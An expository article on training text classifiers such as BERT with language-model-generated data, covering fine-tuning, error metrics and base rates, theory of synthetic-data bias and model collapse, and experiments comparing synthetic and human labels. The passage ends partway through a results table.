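# Training text classifiers on data generated by language models

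## How a text classifier is trained and how its errors are counted

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. It might label a message as spam or harmless, a review as favourable or unfavourable, or a news article as one of twenty topics. Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, mail services use them to filter spam, and hospitals use them on clinical notes. Early classifiers applied hand-written rules. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (Rostam and Kertész, 2025) describes how programs that learn from examples replaced those rules, and how deep neural networks later replaced the simpler learning programs.

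This kind of learning needs examples labelled with the right answer. People have usually supplied them by collecting real messages and labelling each one. Developers now also use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can write and answer questions on request. Synthetic data usually means training examples whose text, label or both came from such a model, which is called the generator. Real data is text that people wrote in the setting where the classifier will run, with labels that people have checked.

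### Fine-tuning a small model

Much of the research on synthetic data uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its relatives. BERT is small by present standards. Its base version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the network adjusted its parameters to predict hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all. This stage needs no labels, because the hidden words are the answers. Fine-tuning then uses labelled examples to adapt the network to one task.

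Suppose the task is to spot scam messages. Software splits a message into word pieces and puts a special marker in front of them. The network converts that marker, in the context of all the words after it, into a list of 768 numbers. A new output layer, the only part that fine-tuning adds, multiplies those numbers by a set of weights to give one score for "scam" and one for "harmless", and a function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that sum to one. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the category on the label. A scam that receives a scam probability of 0.2 gets a penalty of 1.61, and one that receives 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11. After each batch of examples, the program shifts all the parameters, old and new, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Devlin and colleagues used batches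 of 32 and went through the data three times on one standard set of tasks. Each of their results takes at most an hour to reproduce on a single Cloud TPU, a Google chip for neural networks.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced a successor to BERT, pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and described BERT-type models as still frequently used for classification.

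Price is one reason to fine-tune a small model rather than ask a large one about every message. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with two large models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, the small models cost between $5.73 and $10.44 per million texts and the large ones between $276 and $1,272. The best small model was also more accurate there, scoring 94.6 against 91.4. On IMDB film reviews, the large models scored higher, 96.5 to 94.8.

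Those small models had 120,000 labelled news items, which few teams starting on a new task can match. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) capped the labelled examples at about 10,000 and used newer large models, and the small and large models' scores were closer. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, beat a 27-billion-parameter model on AG News (90.6% to 89.0%) but lost to it on a noisy task with twenty topics (67.2% to 71.8%) and on product reviews (93.5% to 97.8%). DistilBERT took about 5 milliseconds per text, while the prompted models took roughly 9 to 32 seconds, including time spent generating intermediate reasoning.

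A team that owns a fine-tuned model can also keep sensitive text on its own machines, freeze the version and reproduce an old decision. It gets a numerical score for every message, which Valdes Gonzalez points out many commercial interfaces to large models do not provide in a comparable form. The two approaches also work well together. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a system that passes a text to a large model (the old GPT-3.5) only when a small one has low confidence. This costs 4.4% as much as using the large model throughout.

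So the small model makes most sense when there is a lot of text to classify and labelled examples exist. Training on synthetic data is an attempt to get the low running cost without first paying for labels.

### Three kinds of synthetic data

*Data Augmentation using Large Language Models* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by what the generator contributes. It also includes a category for joint work by people and models, but three basic operations cover most of the field.

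- Data labelling: the text is human and the label comes from the model. A customer once received "Your parcel is on hold, pay $1.99 to release it." The generator gets this message, along with the question whether it is a scam, and returns the label "scam".
- Data reformation, which in practice mostly means paraphrase: the generator rewords a human example, and the new version inherits the old label. The parcel message becomes "We could not deliver your package. A fee of $1.99 will free it for delivery", still with the label "scam".
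- Data creation: the developer fixes the label first and orders a text to fit it. Asked for a scam message, the generator writes "Hi Mum, I dropped my phone in the sink and this is my new number. Can you pay my rent today?"

These three operations carry different risks. Model labels can be wrong, but the messages are ones that people really sent. A paraphrase usually stays close to an example somebody has checked, so it also adds little that is new. Text written from an instruction alone can cover scams missing from the collection, but it may not resemble what real scammers write, or even fit its label. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) makes this its main distinction, separating generation anchored to existing samples from generation without an anchor. All three operations differ from repeatedly training models on model output, which can lead to model collapse, where models lose rare content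 and then quality.

Researchers distinguish zero-shot from few-shot generation of training texts. In zero-shot generation, the language model receives a description of the task but no examples. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, generated texts this way by giving GPT-3.5 a fixed sequence of prompts. They first gave it a context ("Imagine you are a movie reviewer on the IMDB platform"), then asked for a review with a given sentiment and word limit. After every ten short texts, or after each long one, they asked for something more diverse. This produced 3,000 texts for each label.

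Few-shot generation adds some real examples to the prompt. Li and colleagues drew them at random from a pool holding a tenth of the real training data, and told the generator that it "cannot simply modify or rewrite" them. Without that instruction the method shades into paraphrase. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, accordingly test paraphrase, zero-shot generation and generation from three examples as separate strategies. A variant that Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, describe has the generator list topics first and then write one text per topic, to spread the output more widely. (The same two terms apply to classification: a large model that labels a message with no examples in its prompt is a zero-shot classifier.)

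Generated training data is appealing because it is cheap. Nadăs and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,000 labelled film-review sentences cost $221 to $300 from people and $14.37 from GPT-3. But in the same comparison, a classifier trained on 6,000 of the GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, while one trained on 3,000 examples from people reached 88%.

### Counting the errors

A fine-tuned classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the team must choose a threshold above which the classifier flags the message. In its introductory course on machine learning, Google warns against the obvious choice of 0.5 when spam is very rare or when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is also a poor guide when one category is rare.

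Once the threshold is in place, every message falls into one of four groups. Flagged scams are true positives (TP) and missed scams are false negatives (FN). Harmless messages that the classifier flags are false positives (FP), and those it leaves alone are true negatives (TN). A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix, and the usual measures all follow from it:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of scams that the classifier finds. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
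- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of scams that it misses. This equals one minus recall.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless messages that it flags. One minus this rate is specificity.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged messages that really are scams.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.

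The base rate is the share of texts that are positive, here the share of messages that are scams. If 10,000 messages have a base rate of 5%, 500 are scams and 9,500 are harmless. Classifier A has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate, while classifier B has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Scams found (TP) | 300 | 400 |
| Scams missed (FN) | 200 | 100 |
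| Harmless messages flagged (FP) | 95 | 475 |
| Harmless messages left alone (TN) | 9,405 | 9,025 |
| Precision | 76% | 46% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 94.3% |

A has the higher F1, and B has the higher balanced accuracy. B's false positive rate is 5%, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber scams nineteen to one. This sharply lowers its precision and therefore its F1. Balanced accuracy weights recall and specificity equally, so B's gain of 20 points in recall outweighs its loss of 4 points in specificity. Accuracy isn't useful here, since a program that flagged nothing would score 95%, which is higher than B's score.

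Classifiers A and B differ in their error balance, the way their mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives. They could be the same model at two thresholds, because lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate. Training on generated data can also shift the error balance. If a study reports only F1 or only balanced accuracy, this shift may look like a simple gain or loss when one kind of error has replaced the other.

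Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a real case of the same conflict. They compared two classifiers for safety violations on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of them positive. The first had recall of 0.76 and specificity of 0.85, and the second had 0.57 and 0.92. F1 and accuracy ranked the second classifier higher, while balanced accuracy ranked the first higher. Collot and colleagues consider balanced accuracy correct, and their argument is sound for their purpose, which is to compare how often different language models misbehave. If the true frequency of violations is x, the classifier flags a share of examples equal to recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x). The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy is higher exactly when that multiplier is higher.

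A filter has a different purpose, since each of its errors affects someone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. They object to F1 because it ignores true negatives, and to balanced accuracy because it treats recall and specificity as equally important, which they say is almost never right in medicine. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. In a test on 894 women, the model caught 414 of 434 malignant tumours at that threshold and wrongly flagged 164 of 460 benign ones. That false positive rate of 36% would be very bad for a spam filter, but here it follows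 from a deliberate judgement that missing a cancer does more harm than operating unnecessarily.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between A and B. B catches 100 more scams than A but also flags 380 more harmless messages, so it is the better filter only if missing a scam does more than 3.8 times the harm of a false alarm. At this base rate, balanced accuracy counts one missed scam as much as nineteen false alarms. Some services would accept that ratio and others would not. Each service should decide how to weigh the two errors, and reporting recall and the false positive rate separately lets it do so.

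Macro-F1 and AUROC are also common in the research. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It needs no threshold, so it helps show whether a model has become better at separating the categories or has only traded false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

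### Why the test set must be real

All these figures come from a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. If the same generator wrote both the training set and the test set, both will lack the kinds of text it doesn't produce. For example, if it never writes the abrupt, misspelled scams that people receive, the classifier will not learn to catch them, and the test will not reveal these misses.

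Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, demonstrated the effect with prostate cancer records. They built generators of different depths (numbers of layers) and trained a classifier on the output of each. On synthetic test records, accuracy was far too high, and much higher with the deeper generator. On real patients, the classifiers did about equally well whichever generator had supplied their training data. These were tables of patient data, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about text. But the cause applies to text too, because a test set drawn from the generator measures agreement with the generator.

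A synthetic test set also has an arbitrary base rate. Generators usually produce equal numbers for each label, as in the procedure of Li and colleagues, and precision depends heavily on that proportion:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate. With half the messages scams and both classifiers' rates unchanged, B's precision rises from 46% to 94%. Its F1 becomes 0.86 against 0.75 for A, so the ranking reverses. The crossover comes when about one message in ten is a scam. A real test set with extra positives added has the same problem, though there the formula can restore the precision to expect in use, provided the added positives are typical ones.

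Real positives are hard to find when they are rare, and this is when teams are most tempted to generate a test set. Having too few positives makes the results imprecise. With 50 scams in the test set, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and with 500 the margin is about 4. The team also needs separate labelled messages for choosing the threshold, since a threshold tuned on the test set makes the classifier look better than it is.

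## Theory of when generated examples help a classifier

Adding generated examples to a training set reduces the errors that come from having few examples, but it also biases the classifier towards the generator's mistakes. Most of the theory is about which effect is larger. Both effects also appear in the simpler problem of estimating an average.

### A toy model

Suppose a team wants to estimate the average μ of some quantity and has n real measurements, which scatter around μ with variance σ². It also has m synthetic measurements. These have the same variance but scatter around μ + b, where b is the generator's bias. The team pools everything and takes the mean, which has an expected squared error of

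error = σ²/(n + m) + (mb/(n + m))².

The first term is the variance of the mean, the part of the error that comes from random sampling. Every extra measurement, real or synthetic, reduces it. The second term is the squared bias. Synthetic measurements make up a share m/(n + m) of the pool, so they shift the mean by that share of b. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) starts from a version of this formula that covers many averages at once.

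With 100 real measurements and σ = 1, the error without synthetic data is 0.0100. The effect of adding synthetic measurements depends heavily on b:

| Synthetic measurements added | Error if b = 0.1 | Error if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 14 | 0.0089 | 0.0094 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0340 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |

A hundred synthetic measurements cut the error by a quarter in one case and raise it by half in the other. To find the best amount, write p for the synthetic share m/(n + m). The error becomes σ²(1 − p)/n + p²b², and setting its derivative to zero gives

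best synthetic share = σ²/(2nb²), capped at 1.

For b = 0.1, the best share of synthetic measurements is one half, or 100 measurements. For b = 0.2, it is one eighth, or about 14. At twice the best share, the error is the same as with no synthetic measurements, so for b = 0.2, using more than about 33 makes the error larger than using none.

Synthetic data helps most when real data is scarce, because the number of real measurements is in the formula's denominator. If b is still 0.2 but the team has only 10 real measurements, the formula gives 1.25, which is capped at 1, so the team should add as many synthetic measurements as it can. As it adds more, the error falls from 0.1 towards 0.04. With 1,000 real measurements, the best number of synthetic measurements to add is about 13, and they lower the error by less than 1%. An unlimited supply from this generator is only as informative as 25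 real measurements (σ²/b²), so it helps a team with 10 much more than a team with 1,000.

The team does not know the generator's bias, b. It could estimate b by comparing the real and synthetic averages, but with 100 real measurements the real average is uncertain by about 0.1, which is also the difference between the helpful generator and the harmful one. The team is therefore least able to estimate the bias when real data is scarce, which is also when synthetic data could help most.

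### Weights and mixing ratios

The toy model counts a synthetic measurement as equal to a real one, and it need not. Jain and colleagues give the synthetic average a weight α and the real average a weight 1 − α, whatever the two sample sizes. The error is then

α²(b² + σ²/m) + (1 − α)²σ²/n,

and the best α is (σ²/n)/(b² + σ²/m + σ²/n). With 100 measurements of each kind and b = 0.2, the best weight is one sixth. The error falls to 0.0083, whereas equal treatment raised it to 0.0150. In fact the error with the best weight is always below the error from real data alone, however bad the generator. If b = 1, the gain is about 1%.

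Jain and colleagues use Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics, to explain why even data from a hopeless source can help. When three or more averages are estimated at once, pulling the estimates towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount reduces the total expected error. Here the synthetic average serves as that point. The guarantee depends on choosing the weight well, and for a classifier they suggest trying several weights and keeping the one that does best on held-out real examples.

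They also propose a way to predict the result before generating much synthetic data. The developer trains some models on real examples only and others on synthetic examples only, and records how the error on real data falls as each set grows. A formula then combines the two curves to predict the error for any mixture of the two and any weight on the synthetic examples. They tested this with IMDB film reviews as the real data and reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and Goodreads as the substitute. Without weighting, the error sometimes rose as they added substitute reviews, but at the best weight it kept falling. The test supports the method, but people wrote all of the reviews, so it provides little evidence about how biased a language model's reviews would be.

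Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, derived a best ratio for kernel regression, a method that fits a smooth function to data. They treated the generator as a second function and pulled the fitted function towards it, with a strength equal to the ratio of synthetic to real examples. Their bound on the error is U-shaped. A little pull steadies the fit, and too much makes it copy the generator's mistakes. The best number of synthetic examples grows in proportion to

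N^((12r + 1)/(16r + 1)),

where N is the number of real examples and r, which is at least ½, describes how smooth the functions are. The exponent lies between 0.75 and 0.78. If real data grows sixteenfold, the best amount of synthetic data grows only eight- or ninefold, and the best ratio roughly halves.

The toy model limits synthetic data more strictly, because its best number of synthetic measurements levels off near σ²/(2b²) however much real data is added. That limit is 12.5 for σ = 1 and b = 0.2. Shidani and colleagues derived their exponent by minimising an upper bound on the error, so it is a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to the exact amount of synthetic data to use. In both results, the best synthetic share falls as real data accumulates, and the best amount of synthetic data is unlimited if the generator is perfect. Shidani and colleagues found the predicted U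 shape in experiments on small photographs and on brain scans. The best ratios measured on text are covered later, with the experiments on mixing.

### Why a fixed share leaves an error floor

If a team instead keeps a fixed mix, such as half real and half synthetic, as its collection grows, the variance in the toy model shrinks towards zero but the bias term p²b² stays the same. With b = 0.2 and a half-synthetic pool, the error never falls below 0.01, so even a million measurements mixed this way do no better than 100 real ones.

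Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved that the same floor exists in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. When there are many more examples than features,

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where d is the number of features, n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared gap between the answers that the real and synthetic labelling rules give. This is the toy formula with c in place of b and with d quantities to estimate instead of one. Dohmatob and colleagues call the result strong model collapse. Model collapse usually refers to repeated training on model output, but this floor appears in a single round.

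The proof assumes that real and synthetic inputs follow the same normal distribution. Only the rule that turns an input into a label differs, by a random amount, and the labels also contain random noise. It also assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that the model is either linear or a simplified neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer.

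Dohmatob and colleagues stress that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause strong collapse, in the sense that the error eventually stops falling. But the floor it reaches depends on the square of the synthetic share. In the toy model with b = 0.2, a 1% share leaves an error floor of 0.000004, and reaching that error with real data alone would require 250,000 measurements. A team with 5,000 labelled messages would never notice the floor. At a 50% share, it is 2,500 times higher.

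Dohmatob and colleagues also ran experiments in settings that their theory's assumptions do not cover. On images of handwritten digits, with synthetic labels from another network, the error levelled off as training data grew, and this plateau disappeared only as the synthetic share approached zero. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on children's stories mixed with stories generated by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the model's improvement. They expected a plateau eventually but did not reach one.

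Their conclusion that reweighting can't prevent strong collapse is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that well-weighted synthetic data always helps. Any fixed weight above zero on the synthetic data leaves a floor on the error, but the best weight in Jain and colleagues' formula shrinks towards zero as the number of real examples grows, and the floor shrinks with it.

Both analyses describe the model that best fits the training data and leave out how training reaches it. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, followed the training itself. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters a little after each example or batch. If training shuffles real and synthetic examples together, their bound on the error has four parts. Two are present in any training, namely what remains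 of the starting point's error and the noise in the labels. The third is a fluctuation that comes from switching at random between two sources, and it fades as the data grows. The fourth is drift:

drift = p²‖(I − ∏(I − γₜH))δ‖²_H.

Here δ is the difference between the synthetic and real labelling rules, H describes how the input features vary together, and γₜ is the size of training step t. The product ∏(I − γₜH) measures how much the starting parameters still matter after training. It shrinks towards zero, which leaves p²‖δ‖²_H, the squared synthetic share times the squared mismatch. This term remains because real examples pull the parameters towards the real rule and synthetic examples pull them towards the synthetic one, so on average the parameters settle a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. More examples of both kinds only bring the parameters closer to that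 wrong point.

Li and Zou assume linear regression, a single pass through the data, and step sizes that decrease on a set schedule. As in Dohmatob and colleagues' proof, real and synthetic examples share inputs and differ in their labels. The floor also requires that the number of directions the model has to learn grows more slowly than the amount of data.

The order of training makes a large difference. If the model trains on all the synthetic examples first and then on the real ones, the floor vanishes as both sets grow, even if the synthetic share stays the same. The synthetic examples then affect only the point from which the real stage starts, and enough real data erases that influence. Li and Zou give an exact condition for a model with one parameter. Let θ be the right value, w₀ the value before any training, δ the synthetic rule's error and σ₂² the variance of the noise in synthetic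 labels. Training first on M synthetic examples lowers the final error if and only if

δ² + σ₂²/M < (w₀ − θ)².

The synthetic stage helps only if it leaves the parameter closer to the truth than it was at the start. Suppose the starting value is off by 0.3, the synthetic rule is off by 0.2, and σ₂ = 1. The synthetic stage then helps if it has more than 20 examples. If the synthetic rule is off by 0.3 or more, no number of synthetic examples is enough. The real stage multiplies the benefit or harm by a factor that shrinks with each real example, so whether to use synthetic data matters most to teams with little real data.

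### Wrong labels

Because both floor results assume that the inputs are the same and only the labels differ, they fit one use of a generator best: labelling real messages. A generator that writes its own messages can go wrong in a second way. The probability of meeting a text x with label y is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often the text occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each label is, given the text. Wrong labels distort the second factor. Unrepresentative text distorts the first, even if every label is correct.

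Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, analyse the labelling case by splitting the classifier's error into two parts. Let P be the true label probabilities for a text, P_S the probabilities with which the generator assigns labels, and P̂ the probabilities that the trained classifier gives. Then, on average over training sets,

KL(P ‖ P̂) ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + KL(P_S ‖ P̂).

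KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum over labels of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)), and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. It also equals the increase in the usual training penalty when a classifier predicts Q instead of the true P. The first term on the right is the generator's error. The second is estimation error, caused by the classifier seeing a limited number of the generator's labels.

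Suppose that four in five messages of a certain kind are scams, but the generator labels half of them "scam" and half "harmless". The first term is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With a few labels, the classifier might estimate the scam probability at 0.4 or 0.6, but with a million its estimate will be very close to 0.5 and the second term will be almost zero. The first term will still be about 0.19, because it doesn't depend on the number of labels. Extra labels make the classifier match the generator more closely, including its mistakes. Lu and Smith use this to explain why the classifiers in their experiments stopped improving early.

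The split is approximate. An exact version would average the second term over the true labels, but the difference is small when the generator is nearly right. A large first term does not always mean many wrong decisions. If a generator flips one label in five at random, a kind of message that is a scam 95% of the time will be labelled "scam" 77% of the time. A well-trained classifier will then score it at 0.77 and still flag it at a threshold of 0.5. Systematic errors, such as labelling every fake delivery notice "harmless", are the dangerous ones, because the classifier learns the wrong answer for a whole class of messages.

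To reduce the first term, the team needs labels from a better source, but only for some texts. Lu and Smith suggest replacing the generator's labels with human ones where the generator is most likely to be wrong. They also point out that, in theory, a team with plenty of unlabelled real text should have the generator label that text instead of writing new examples, because this avoids any error in P(x). Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that, over repeated rounds of training, plain error minimisation can stall once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, although other algorithms still converge.

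### Text that the generator does not write

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study the opposite case, in which every label follows the correct rule but the distribution of synthetic inputs, Q_X, differs from that of real inputs, P_X. Their results depend on coverage, meaning whether the synthetic data includes every kind of input that occurs in reality.

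The favourable case is full coverage, written P_X ≪ Q_X. Any set of inputs that the generator never produces must also have zero probability in reality. Suppose in addition that no kind of input is more than C times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Then a classifier trained on n synthetic examples satisfies

err_P(classifier) − err_P(best) ≲ √(ε + rₙ),

where err_P is the error rate on real data, "best" is the best possible classifier, and ≲ means "at most a constant times". The term ε is the price of using a model that cannot represent the right answer exactly, and rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is the same rate of improvement as for real training data, with a larger constant. A mistake on some kind of input counts at most C times as heavily in reality as it did in training, so driving down the synthetic error drives down the real error too.

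Mixing in real data limits how underrepresented any kind of message can be. If a tenth of the training set is real, no kind of message can be more than ten times as common in reality as in the training set. A fixed share of correctly labelled but unrepresentative text therefore does not create the error floor of strong model collapse, provided the classifier is flexible enough to fit both kinds of text. As the training set grows, the real examples can eventually cover what the generated text leaves out. More data does not correct for a fixed share of wrong labels, because they contradict the real labels on the same inputs.

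Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, rank the items to be learned from most common to rarest and assume that the frequency of item i is proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. The generator reproduces the first k items in the right proportions and omits the rest. A fraction π of the training examples is real. Learning then has three phases. The error falls quickly until the training set has about k^β examples, since by then it probably contains the kth item. The error then plateaus until the set has about k^β/π examples, which may take a long time. Items beyond rank k occur only in the real part, so they take 1/π times as many examples to appear as they would if all the data were real. After the plateau, learning resumes at a pace set by the real examples alone.

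For example, suppose the items are types of scam, β = 1.5, and the generator writes only the 100 most common types. If a tenth of the training data is real, progress slows at around 1,000 examples and picks up again at around 10,000, though the theory doesn't specify the exact multipliers. Wang and colleagues saw the three phases in an image classification task with many rare categories. Real generators rarely have such a clean cut-off, but common settings do remove rare content, such as top-p sampling, which discards the least likely words at each step.

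The situation is worse when the training set contains no real data and the generator misses part of reality. Odunlami and colleagues split the real distribution into a covered part and an uncovered part. They then imagine a classifier that gives the best answer on every covered input and the opposite answer on every uncovered one. If the model is flexible enough to come within ε of this behaviour, its synthetic error is within ε of the best possible, while its error on the uncovered part is within ε of the worst possible. When real and synthetic inputs do not overlap at all,

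err_Q(classifier) ≤ err_Q(best) + ε, but err_P(classifier) ≥ 1 − err_P(best) − ε.

On a task that allows perfect classification, such a classifier is almost always right on synthetic data and almost always wrong on real data. Even unlimited synthetic data would not reveal this failure, because the classifier differs from the best one only on inputs that the synthetic data does not cover.

This holds even if the two distributions are extremely close in Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the synthetic inputs to turn them into real ones. Shidani and colleagues' bound for general models uses the same distance, but avoids the problem by requiring the model's output to change only gradually between similar inputs.

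Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee with the same kind of requirement, called a Lipschitz condition. Suppose the classifier's score is positive for "scam" and negative for "harmless", and can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance between inputs. A synthetic message with a score of 4 then guarantees a positive score for everything within a distance of 2. If the true rule also changes gradually, the correct label stays the same within some distance as well. Taking the smaller of these two distances around every synthetic input that the classifier gets right gives a safe region U, and

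err_P(classifier) − err_P(best) ≤ P_X(X ∉ U).

The extra error on real data is at most the share of real inputs that lie outside the safe region. This bound formalizes the intuition that synthetic examples should be close to real ones, and it improves when the classifier is confidently right on the synthetic examples. But the bound is hard to apply because the safe distance depends on the true rule, which is unknown.

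A language model that samples freely gives almost any message at least a tiny probability, so its coverage of text is formally complete. But if a real kind of scam is a million times rarer in the model's output than in real messages, C is at least a million and the guarantee is useless at any realistic sample size.

### The worst case and ordinary training

Odunlami and colleagues tested whether the worst case can occur with modern generators. They started with 10,400 photographs of four types of big cat and four types of bear from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four image generators turned the descriptions into 32,200 synthetic images. Although many of these looked photorealistic, a neural network distinguished them from the real photographs with almost perfect accuracy, which suggests that the two sets barely overlap.

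They then deliberately trained a bad classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. It misclassified 0.5% of the synthetic images and 99.25% of the real ones.

Odunlami and colleagues say that a model trained on inverted labels would almost certainly never arise in normal training. To see which models do arise, they trained 90 networks from 14 families on synthetic images alone. Networks with lower error on synthetic images generally had lower error on real ones too. For the generator with the closest relationship, a linear fit on synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in real error. The data does not guarantee this agreement, so they attribute it to the networks' tendency to learn rules that carry over to similar inputs. Why networks do this is an open question.

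The finding is encouraging, but it concerns images, and a correlation means only that synthetic tests can help to rank models, not that they can predict how many errors each will make in use. Ordinary training can also fail when coverage is poor. In a two-dimensional simulation, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the synthetic data away from the real data and across the boundary between the two categories, so that one category slowly vanished from the training set. At one intermediate distance, some runs still reached the lowest possible error on real data while others did no better than guessing. All the runs used the same training procedure, and how well a run had learned the synthetic data did not indicate which of these results it would produce.

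## Experiments that replace human text or human labels

The most direct way to compare real and synthetic training data is to train the same classifier on each and test both versions on the same real texts. In some experiments, a language model generates both the text and the label. In others, it only labels human text. The two errors in the theory are wrong labels and unrepresentative text. Experiments that replace only the labels isolate the first error, while those with generated text usually combine both.

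### Generated text and subjective tasks

In 2023, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts for each label in ten classification tasks. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with more pre-training, on these texts or on an equal number of real ones, and repeated each run three times. These are some of BERT's macro-F1 scores on real test sets:

| Task | Real data | Synthetic, no real examples in prompt | Synthetic, real examples in prompt |
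|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Text-message spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Across all ten tasks, BERT lost an average of 18.6 points when the prompt included no real examples and 8.0 points when it included some. RoBERTa lost about 17 and 7 points, respectively. Adding real examples therefore more than halved the loss, but it requires some human data.

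Li and colleagues suspected that the loss depends on how subjective a task is. To rank the tasks, they showed ten pairs of them to each of 54 crowd workers, who chose the more objective task in each pair. They defined a task as objective if clear features of the text settle the label without personal interpretation. Each possible pair received about 12 judgements. The researchers used these to decide which task in each pair was more subjective, and a sorting algorithm ordered the tasks to fit those comparisons. Tasks whose comparisons formed a circle shared a rank. News topics ranked as the most objective. On the six most subjective tasks, BERT lost 27.4 points on average without real examples in the prompt, compared with 5.5 points on the other four.

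The same pattern appeared within tasks. Li and colleagues had crowd workers label a sample of test texts and measured how much the workers agreed on each one. In eight of the ten tasks, the classifier trained on synthetic data was more accurate on texts where the workers agreed more. Classifiers trained on real data showed the same trend, but usually more weakly. Training on synthetic data therefore seems to make ambiguous texts, which are hard for any classifier, even harder to classify.

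Subjectivity may explain only part of the largest losses. On humour, the crowd workers barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet BERT scored 97% after training on real data. A classifier can hardly be that accurate on a question that divides people unless it uses other cues, such as differences in format between the jokes and the ordinary texts in that collection. A generator that has never seen the collection cannot reproduce such cues, which would also explain why real examples in the prompt recovered 31 of the 41 lost points. The sarcasm task also combines very low agreement (0.01) with a high score from real data.

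Irony was the only task on which synthetic training data gave better results than real data. When the prompt included real examples, synthetic data led to scores 9.3 points higher for both BERT and RoBERTa. Li and colleagues suggest that writing ironic posts is a creative task with few formal constraints, which suits a language model. But writing jokes and sarcastic headlines is also creative, and synthetic data gave worse results than real data on both. Irony was also the task on which real training data produced its lowest scores, so there was more room for improvement.

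### Machine labels on human text

Lu and Smith replaced only the labels. They trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 examples, using film reviews, product descriptions, political manifestos and tweets containing hate speech or offensive language. The labels came either from people or from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters. Each model's prompt contained three examples. Lu and Smith trained every classifier five times and recorded the share of test texts that received the same prediction in all five runs. Each cell below gives accuracy, macro-F1 and that share, all in per cent.

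| Texts | Human labels | Labels from 3B model | Labels from 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 / 93.8 / 90 | 93.3 / 93.3 / 90 | 93.0 / 92.9 / 87 |
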